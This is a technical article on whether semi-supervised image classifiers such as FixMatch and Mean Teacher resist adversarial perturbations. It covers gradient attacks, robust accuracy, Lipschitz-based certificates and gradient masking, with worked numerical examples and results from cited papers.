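# Adversarial robustness of semi-supervised image classifiers and the effect of smoothness regularisers

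## Semi-supervised image classifiers and adversarial attacks

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, car or horse. Most classifiers today are neural networks, usually trained by supervised learning, in which every training image has a label. Labelling costs money and sometimes requires an expert, while unlabelled images are cheap. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled set. On the standard benchmarks, its accuracy is now close to that of supervised learning with every image labelled.

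An attacker can make a neural network misclassify an image by changing its pixels very slightly, in a carefully chosen way, although a person sees no difference. Semi-supervised methods mostly work by making a model's predictions vary smoothly between similar images, which might also make the model harder to fool. Whether it does is a separate question from whether unlabelled images help when a model is trained to resist such attacks.

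### Learning from mostly unlabelled images

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) describe both in *Mean teachers are better role models*. Each dataset contains colour images in ten classes. The images are 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of things like horses, cats, cars and aeroplanes. SVHN has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images. Each is a close-up of a house number, and its class is the digit in the centre.

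Researchers turn a labelled dataset into a semi-supervised problem by ignoring most of its labels. On CIFAR-10 they typically keep 250 labels (25 per class) or 4,000, and treat the remaining images as unlabelled. In *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020) stress that any gain should be measured against a strong baseline, which is the same network trained on the labelled images alone. Tarvainen and Valpola's 13-layer baseline reached a clean accuracy (the share of unmodified test images classified correctly) of 79.3% when trained on only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.2% when trained with all 50,000 labels, and semi-supervised methods try to close this gap by using the unlabelled images.

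Four methods come up again and again in work on robustness.

Pseudo-labelling is the simplest semi-supervised method. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) dates its first use in deep vision models to Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013). Lee trained the network on each unlabelled image as if the class it currently rated most probable were the true label. Lee increased the weight of these pseudo-labels slowly, because too much weight on them disrupts learning from the real labels.

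Mean Teacher, the method of Tarvainen and Valpola, uses two copies of the network: a student trained by gradient descent and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. For every image, labelled or not, the training loss includes the squared difference between the two networks' predictions, each computed under different random noise.

*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) guesses a label for each unlabelled image by averaging the network's predictions for two randomly flipped and cropped versions of it and sharpening the average towards its most probable class. It then trains the network on weighted averages of pairs of images and of their labels (mixup), drawing the pairs from both labelled and unlabelled images.

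*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) takes a pseudo-label from the network's prediction for a weakly altered copy of an image, flipped or shifted by up to an eighth of its width. If the network gives that class a probability of at least 0.95, FixMatch trains it to predict the same class for a heavily distorted copy.

Sohn and colleagues also ran all four methods in one codebase, with the same small network of 1.5 million parameters. The clean accuracies below are converted from their error rates.

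| Method | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 250 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 50.2% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 90.1% |
| Mean Teacher | 67.7% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| MixMatch | 89.0% | 93.6% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| FixMatch | 94.9% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

In experiments by Berthelot and colleagues, a network of the same size trained with every label reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.4% on SVHN. FixMatch with 250 labels is therefore about one point less accurate on CIFAR-10 and no less accurate on SVHN. However, the codebase also affects accuracy considerably. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Berthelot and colleagues reached only 52.7% using Mean Teacher, fifteen points less than Sohn and colleagues did. Since two groups can differ this much on clean accuracy, differences in robustness between papers call for even more caution.

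All four methods assume that nearby images have the same label. In Ouali and colleagues' more careful version, images form clusters, each cluster mostly belongs to one class, and the decision boundary (the surface in image space where the predicted class changes) should therefore run through the sparse regions between clusters. According to Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, the network first fits the few labelled images, then becomes confident about unlabelled images close to them. Once it is confident enough, the training procedure treats those images as labelled too, and the labels spread outwards. Carlini adds that this works because small changes to an image usually change a network's output only a little. This holds for most small changes, but an attacker can search for the ones that change the output a lot.

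### What an attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such inputs exist using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny.

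If a linear classifier's weights all have size m, an adversarial change of ε = 8/255 to every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts the weighted sum by about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically shift the sum by around εm√n, or 1.7m, where n is the number of pixel values. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small adversarial changes to add up in the same way.

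The perturbation budget, ε, limits the norm of δ, the list of changes the attacker makes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Like earlier work, it uses budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same.

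These two budgets allow different attacks. Under the ℓ∞ budget, all 3,072 values can change by 8/255, giving an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far over 0.5. Under the ℓ2 budget, a single value can change by half the full range if the others stay fixed, or every value can change by about 2.3/255. Neither budget closely matches what "nearby" means in FixMatch. For example, shifting an image sideways by four pixels can change a value near a sharp edge by 100/255, which puts the shifted image well outside the ℓ∞ budget.

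Interpreting a budget also requires knowing the pixel scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the same ℓ∞ limit as ε = 8 because their pixel values run from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that figure does not convert directly to either scale.

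A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the weights and builds adversarial examples on their own model. This can work because different networks often misclassify the same altered images. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target model and uses its outputs to search for adversarial examples, without needing a second model. Carlini's paper studies a different threat, in which the attacker plants images in the unlabelled training data instead of altering the images that a trained model has to classify.

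### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument to a network. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on image x with true label y; it is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs:

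x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps of size α. The operation Π brings the image back inside the budget after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the result must also be a valid image, so values below 0 or above 255 must be clipped too.

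If a pixel's red value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε = 8/255, FGSM moves it to 108 when the gradient there is positive and to 92 when it is negative. Gradients of 0.001 and 5 have the same effect because FGSM uses only the sign. A value of 252 with a positive gradient would move to 260, so it is clipped to 255.

PGD with steps of 2/255 might start the red value at a random point in the allowed range, say 103. Three positive gradients would take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which Π cuts back to 108. Every other value has also changed by then, so the gradient for the red value may be negative on the fourth step, which would lower it to 106. FGSM cannot make that correction because it uses only the gradient at the original image, and it relies on that gradient being a good guide to the whole neighbourhood. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed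 to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on randomly perturbed images as a defence. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and one trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%. Training on FGSM examples reduced this to 17.9%, though only against FGSM. This suggests that semi-supervised methods may offer little protection, since their changes to the images are also mostly random.

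### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Croce and colleagues explain that this is only an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors.

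Robustness estimates can be much too high, depending on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under white-box attacks, its accuracy was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7-step PGD and 45.8% with 20-step PGD. When they ran the 7-step attack on an independently trained copy and transferred the resulting images, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had received only ordinary training, a result that on its own would suggest the network was almost immune to attack.

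Many papers report the attack success rate instead, meaning the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the model misclassify. The link between the two measures follows from a decomposition that Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime*, use. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the model gets it wrong without any attack, or because the model gets it right and an allowed perturbation changes the answer. The success rate looks only at the images that the model gets right to begin with, so

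robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Here is an invented case with 1,000 test images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 800 | 950 |
| Of these, misclassified under attack | 400 | 532 |
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Attack success rate | 50.0% | 56.0% |

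Model B has the higher robust accuracy, even though the attack changes a larger share of its correct answers to wrong ones, because it classified more images correctly before the attack.

This matters particularly for semi-supervised models, because unlabelled images greatly improve clean accuracy when labels are few. In Tarvainen and Valpola's experiments, Mean Teacher raised the clean accuracy of the 13-layer network with 4,000 labels from 79.3% to 87.7%. If an attack succeeded on exactly half of the correctly classified images in both cases, robust accuracy would rise from 39.7% to 43.8%, even though correct predictions were no harder to attack. When a paper reports only one of the two measures and omits clean accuracy, readers cannot tell whether a model resists attacks better or just classifies more clean images correctly.

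### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means choosing perturbations during training that raise the loss, and fitting the model to the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, where S is the set of perturbations within the budget and E is the average over images and labels:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" treats training as a min-max problem, in which the network's weights are chosen to minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing the images. For every batch, Madry et al. ran PGD against the current network (7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10), then took an ordinary training step on the perturbed images instead of the originals. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but when they restarted it from many random points, 100,000 for some images,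 it kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as evidence that much worse perturbations are hard to find with gradients.

The quality of the inner attack mattered. The network trained with FGSM at this budget overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Robust models have since improved considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, all tested at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They averaged 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy, and the most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. On average, clean accuracy was still 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinary model with the same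 or a related architecture.

The min-max problem also requires the true label y of every training image, both to find the perturbation that raises the loss and to train on the perturbed image. To use an unlabelled image in adversarial training, a researcher must either guess its label, as the semi-supervised methods do, or replace the loss with one that compares the model's predictions before and after the perturbation.

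## What smoothness means and when it implies robustness

Comparing a model's predictions before and after a perturbation takes no labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, give a bound that explains why this might be enough to make a model robust. Let f(x) be the class that the model predicts for image x. The natural risk is 1 minus clean accuracy and the adversarial risk is 1 minus robust accuracy. Then

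adversarial risk ≤ natural risk + E [ max_{δ ∈ S} 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) } ]

The second term is the share of images for which an allowed perturbation can change the predicted class. The bound holds because a classifier can be wrong on an attacked image only if it misclassifies the original or the attack changes its prediction. Only the natural risk depends on the true labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate the second term.

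The bound can exceed the adversarial risk because it counts a misclassified image twice if an attacker can also change the model's prediction for it. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attacker can change its prediction for 400 of those and for 150 of the other 200. The adversarial risk is 60%, while the bound is 20% + 55% = 75%.

In practice the second term is larger, even after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 13% of clean test images and 54% of attacked ones, so perturbations must change at least 41% of its predictions. Uesato and colleagues conclude that reducing this term is the key to robustness on new images.

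Semi-supervised methods also discourage changes in prediction on unlabelled images, but the second term involves a maximum over every allowed perturbation. A method can make a model smooth in some other sense without lowering that maximum.

### Four kinds of smoothness

Cicek and Soatto, in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, call a classifier "input smooth" when its predictions withstand the worst perturbation within a small distance. This is almost the same as having a small second term. Other papers use "smooth" for weaker properties. In the table, F(x) is the list of scores a model gives the classes, and f(x) is the class with the highest score.

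| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Stability under random noise | f(x + δ) = f(x) for nearly all randomly drawn δ |
| Linearity between training images | F(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) ≈ λF(x₁) + (1 − λ)F(x₂) for λ between 0 and 1 |
| Lipschitz gradient | ‖∇F(x₁) − ∇F(x₂)‖ ≤ M‖x₁ − x₂‖, with small M |
| Small local Lipschitz constant | ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every x′ within distance r of x, with small L |

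Consistency losses with random noise encourage the first property, mixup encourages the second, and Lipschitz penalties aim at the last.

A linear model shows how different these properties are. Take a model whose score is w·x, with 3,072 inputs and every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. It predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Weights of this size are ordinary. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), networks usually start training with weights whose variance is 1 divided by the number of inputs, which here gives a typical size of 0.018. Suppose an image has a score of 0.5 and no pixel value close enough to 0 or 1 to need clipping.

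By the earlier calculation for linear models, randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8/255 typically moves this score by only about 0.017. Changing the class would take a shift of 0.5, which random changes produce with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change to oppose the corresponding weight moves the score by about 0.96, which is more than enough to change the class.

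Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that for a linear classifier with d inputs, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the prediction. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundary is not too curved. An attacker who can only search a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can still change the prediction with a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest one overall.

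Trained networks behave the same way. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. They measured how often correctly classified images stay correctly classified under uniform random noise, and each network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Stable under noise up to 0.03 | Stable under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
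|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Training with noise made the network more stable under noise but no more robust to the attack. Training against PGD improved both, and it improved stability under noise more than noise training did. So robustness to attacks brings stability under noise, but a model can be very stable under noise and have no robustness to attacks.

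Linearity does not guarantee robustness either. The score w·x is linear everywhere, so it meets the second condition. Its gradient is w at every image, so M = 0 and it meets the third condition too. Both conditions would still hold if the weights were 100 times larger, but the same attack would then move the score by 96. Gyawali, Ghimire and Wang (2020), in *Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization*, point out that mixup encourages a network to be linear between images but does not limit how steep the linear function is.

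Linearity fixes the slope of the score along the line between two training images, and this slope is usually gentle. If the images are an ℓ2 distance of 10 apart and their scores differ by 1, the score changes by 0.1 per unit of distance along that line. But an attacker can choose another direction, such as w, along which the score in the example changes by 0.55 per unit.

What a Lipschitz gradient does limit is the error of a linear approximation. For a single score s,

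| s(x + δ) − s(x) − ∇s(x)·δ | ≤ (M/2) ‖δ‖₂²

When M is small, the gradient at the original image is close to the gradient throughout the neighbourhood, so a one-step attack such as FGSM works nearly as well as a longer one. The score changes little there only if the gradient is also small.

By contrast, a small local Lipschitz constant L directly limits how much an attacker can change the classifier's output, because the bound covers every nearby image, including the one the attacker would pick. This requires L to be small in the norm that the attacker uses.

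A network whose loss is smooth with respect to its weights is not necessarily harder to attack through its input. Cicek and Soatto trained three networks of different widths on a two-dimensional toy dataset. All three learned the same decision boundary, so they were equally robust to changes in the input. However, the wider networks could withstand many more small harmful steps in their weights before the loss rose sharply.

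### The same attack in two norms

In the linear example, L is 0.55 if we measure the perturbation in the ℓ2 norm and 30.7 if we measure it in the ℓ∞ norm. The first figure is the ℓ2 length of w, and the second is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, can move the score by at most 0.28, so it cannot bring the image with a score of 0.5 to the decision boundary. An ℓ∞ attack can do so by changing each value by just over 4/255, about half the usual budget, because the full ℓ∞ budget allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, as calculated earlier.

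Guarantees in ℓ2 offer little assurance against the usual ℓ∞ attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14, which is common in work on networks with a small Lipschitz constant. A perturbation that changes every value equally fits within that budget only if each change is below 0.65/255, which is less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

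Larger images make the ℓ∞ problem worse. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* shows that at the start of training, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can shift a network's output by an amount that grows as ε√d, where d is the input dimension. The shift would stop growing with d only if the average size of the gradient's entries shrank as 1/d or faster, but with the usual starting weights it shrinks as 1/√d.

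### From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee

A Lipschitz constant becomes a guarantee once we know how far the winning class is ahead. Let a be the predicted class. The margin is its lead over the runner-up:

m(x) = F_a(x) − max_{j ≠ a} F_j(x)

Suppose a perturbation δ changes F_a by u and the score of some other class, F_j, by v. The list of scores as a whole moves by at most L‖δ‖₂ (L is the Lipschitz constant here, not the loss), so

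u² + v² ≤ L² ‖δ‖₂²

The lead of class a over class j changes by u − v. The worst case is that F_a falls and F_j rises by the same amount, L‖δ‖₂/√2 each. The lead then shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖₂. Class a must therefore stay ahead of every other class if

‖δ‖₂ < m(x) / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this result for a constant L that holds for all inputs. If L holds only within a distance r of the image, the guarantee covers only perturbations no larger than r. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also states the result for other norms. If both the perturbation and the scores are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then change by the full L‖δ‖ at once.

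The radius depends on the ratio of m to L, so a small L guarantees nothing by itself. Dividing all the scores by 100 divides both L and the margin by 100, which leaves the classifier exactly as easy to attack as before. Brau and colleagues warn that a network built to have L ≤ 1 gives correct but nearly worthless certificates if its training ignores the margin. They also point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong prediction can be certified too, so certified accuracy counts only images that the model classifies correctly with a margin above √2 · L · ε.

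The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the linear example, the true ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.90. If the two class scores are w·x and 0, the certificate gives a radius of only 0.64. If they are w·x/2 and −w·x/2, it gives the full 0.90, even though the predictions are the same. A classifier can also be robust without a Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) considers two training points with different labels and a score that jumps halfway between them. The slope at the jump is infinite, yet each point keeps its label until a perturbation covers half the distance to the other.

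For real networks the certificate can be far too pessimistic. Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012 for a small, ordinarily trained network, while the median adversarial perturbation their attack found was 0.97. Most of this gap came from their estimate of L. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is very hard, so they combined upper bounds for the individual layers, and the result was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. When they trained the network to have large margins relative to this estimate, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the smallest perturbation the attack found was typically only 1.7 times the certified radius. A small certified radius may therefore reflect a loose bound and is not evidence that an attack will succeed.

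### A smooth classifier that is also accurate

A model that predicts "cat" for every image has all four kinds of smoothness. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, no perturbation changes its prediction, and the second term of the risk bound is zero. But it classifies only 10% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal under their training method if the required certified radius is large enough. Smoothness is useful only if the model can still change its prediction between classes, which requires enough distance between them.

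Images with different labels do seem to be far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels, measuring ℓ∞ distance on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, contains larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

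| Dataset | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Two images with different labels have to be more than twice the budget apart, since otherwise an attacker could turn them into the same image. All four datasets meet this condition, although Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few bad examples. In SVHN they removed three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate pair with conflicting labels.

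If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a robust and accurate classifier exists, and the proof constructs one. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and predicts the closest class. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the distance to the cats stays below r, the others stay above r, and the prediction cannot change. Dividing the distances by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. For CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes gives r = 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

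This construction uses all possible members of each class, but a real dataset contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect robustness is possible on every image that might come up. Still, test images are as far from training images of other classes as training images of different classes are from each other, so overlapping classes are unlikely to explain the low robust accuracy of current models. Replacing the full classes with the training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which Prach and Lampert prove also becomes robust with enough data. However, the number of images their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and for a class separation like CIFAR-10's, that number has more than 3,000 digits.

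### Why training may not find it

Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a large enough network can represent a robust function, but that ordinary training does not require it to. To compare networks trained by different methods, Yang and colleagues searched the ℓ∞ neighbourhood of each CIFAR-10 test image for the steepest change in the network's output and averaged the results. Since a search can miss the steepest change, this average underestimates the true local Lipschitz constant. Gradient regularisation penalises large input gradients, and TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by β, on the worst change in prediction that an attack can find.

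| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Measured Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

The robust networks are all much smoother than the ordinary one. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 give almost the same Lipschitz constant, but the TRADES network is twice as accurate under attack. This is compatible with the certificate, because robustness also depends on the margin.

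More smoothing can reduce robustness. In the smaller of two networks that Yang and colleagues trained on MNIST, raising β from 1 to 6 cut the Lipschitz constant from 9.7 to 2.9. Clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5%, and accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The same change made the larger network slightly more robust, so the harm seems to depend on the network's spare capacity.

Robustness often fails to carry over to new images, which is a bigger problem. The adversarially trained network in the table correctly classified about 93% of perturbed training images but only 43.5% of perturbed test images. It had learned to be smooth with a good margin around its training images, but much less so elsewhere.

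Gradient descent may also favour non-robust solutions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that training a two-layer network can lead to a non-robust solution even when a robust one exists, however wide the network is. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends this to data in well-separated clusters, which is close to what semi-supervised methods assume about images. The trained network classifies new examples well but is easy to attack. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a mechanism for this. A robust network for such data can use a separate neuron for each cluster, but gradient descent averages the clusters' features together, which reduces robustness by a factor that grows as √k for k clusters. These theorems cover small networks and idealised data, so they show that well-separated clusters do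 not guarantee robustness in general, but they do not establish how much this matters for CIFAR-10.

Robustness also depends on the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which every input but the last is randomly +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of those inputs. The last input is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label. A classifier that reads only this sign is always right, but an attacker can erase the number with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function instead, which means memorising the label for each combination of the other inputs. With 23 inputs and 50,000 training examples, the average robust accuracy of any learning method is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

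CIFAR-10 shares some of these properties. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the total variance, and an ordinary network still reached about 85% clean accuracy. An ordinary network can therefore rely on patterns so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite them. When they kept only the 16 strongest directions, which hold 72% of the variance, accuracy was about 43%. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 could fit the full training set almost perfectly with large certified radii, so capacity did not limit their performance on test images. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five points.

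## Gradient masking and how to test for it

Most of the robustness figures so far come from attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. If the gradient carries no useful information, such an attack can fail even though an adversarial example exists within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR that year and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and cut the accuracy of four to 0%. The two defences that did not depend on masking both used adversarial training.

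Masking can also appear in networks that nobody meant to defend, and smoothness regularisers can encourage it.

### How gradients become useless

One cause is overconfidence. The last step of most classifiers, the softmax, turns class scores into probabilities. With two classes, let m be the margin of the true class over the other and p the probability that the model gives the true class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, and its gradient are

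L = log(1 + e^(−m))

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇m

When the margin is large, p is almost 1 and the gradient of the loss is almost 0, even if the margin changes steeply. A tiny gradient does not stop FGSM or PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, because they use only its sign. But if the gradient is rounded to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the attack does not move the image.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, traced this rounding in networks they had trained to recognise filled-in bubbles on scanned ballots. For one image, the two class scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and it came out as 0. A similar-looking image had scores of 18.5 and −18.1, so its wrong class got a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient did not vanish.

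Rescaling the scores can remove this kind of masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD against a published CIFAR-10 model and found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so the attack had little effect. Dividing all the class scores by a constant changed no predictions, but it gave PGD usable gradients and a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

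Sharp curvature is another cause, because the gradient is correct at the image but the loss behaves differently a short distance away. Other models contain steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the k largest outputs of each layer to zero, so tiny changes to the image can change which outputs are kept and make the predictions jump. If a model makes random changes to its input or computation, a single gradient describes only one random draw. Some defences run an optimisation loop before classifying, and gradients can vanish or explode when backpropagated through it.

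### An adversarial example that the gradient misses

Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, allow a change of up to 8, and hold all other values fixed. Let t be the change, and suppose that the margin is

m(t) = 1 − 0.1t − 0.06t² + 0.01t³

The model classifies the image correctly as long as m is positive.

| Change t | −5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
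| Margin m | −1.25 | −0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 1.48 |

At t = 0 the slope is −0.1, so raising the pixel value lowers the margin. FGSM therefore jumps to t = 8, where the margin is 1.48 and the model is more confident than before. PGD with steps of 2 moves to 2, 4 and 6, then keeps alternating between 4 and 6, with a margin of at least 0.28. Lowering the value by 4 would have changed the class.

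To the left of the image, the margin first rises slightly, to 1.04 at t = −0.7, and this hump keeps any attack that starts at the image from finding the adversarial region. PGD reaches the region from any start to the left of the hump. Those starts cover 46% of the allowed range, so the probability that ten random restarts all miss the region is 0.2%. Random guessing would also work here because 27% of the range is adversarial, but with 3,072 pixel values the adversarial share can be far too small to hit by chance.

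Multiplying the scores by 1,000 also causes saturation. The predictions stay the same, but the margin at t = 0 is now 1,000 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD does not move. Random restarts rarely help unless they land directly on an adversarial value.

### Why smoothness regularisers invite masking

If training penalises the gradient of the loss at each image, the network can shrink this gradient, whose size is (1 − p)‖∇m‖, in two ways. It can reduce the slope of the margin m, which may make it more robust, or it can push p towards 1, which need not move the decision boundary. For example, multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the shortest adversarial perturbation unchanged, but for an image with a margin of 1 and a slope of 1 it cuts the loss gradient from 0.27 to 0.00045. Multiplying them by 100 also leaves the perturbation unchanged and cuts the gradient to about 4 × 10⁻⁴².

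A consistency loss can also be low when the decision boundary is close to an image, because the two predictions agree perfectly if the model gives both versions of the image a probability of 1 for the same class. Supervised training already pushes probabilities towards 1 on labelled images, and pseudo-labels do the same on unlabelled ones. FixMatch, for example, makes the network more certain of predictions it is already confident about.

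A penalty computed only at the image itself, or at small random changes to it, can also produce a margin that is flat near the image and then drops sharply. For example, the margin might stay at 1 for any change up to 3/255 and fall below 0 at 5/255. The gradient at the image would be zero and weak noise would not change the margin, but the decision boundary would still be well within the usual perturbation budget.

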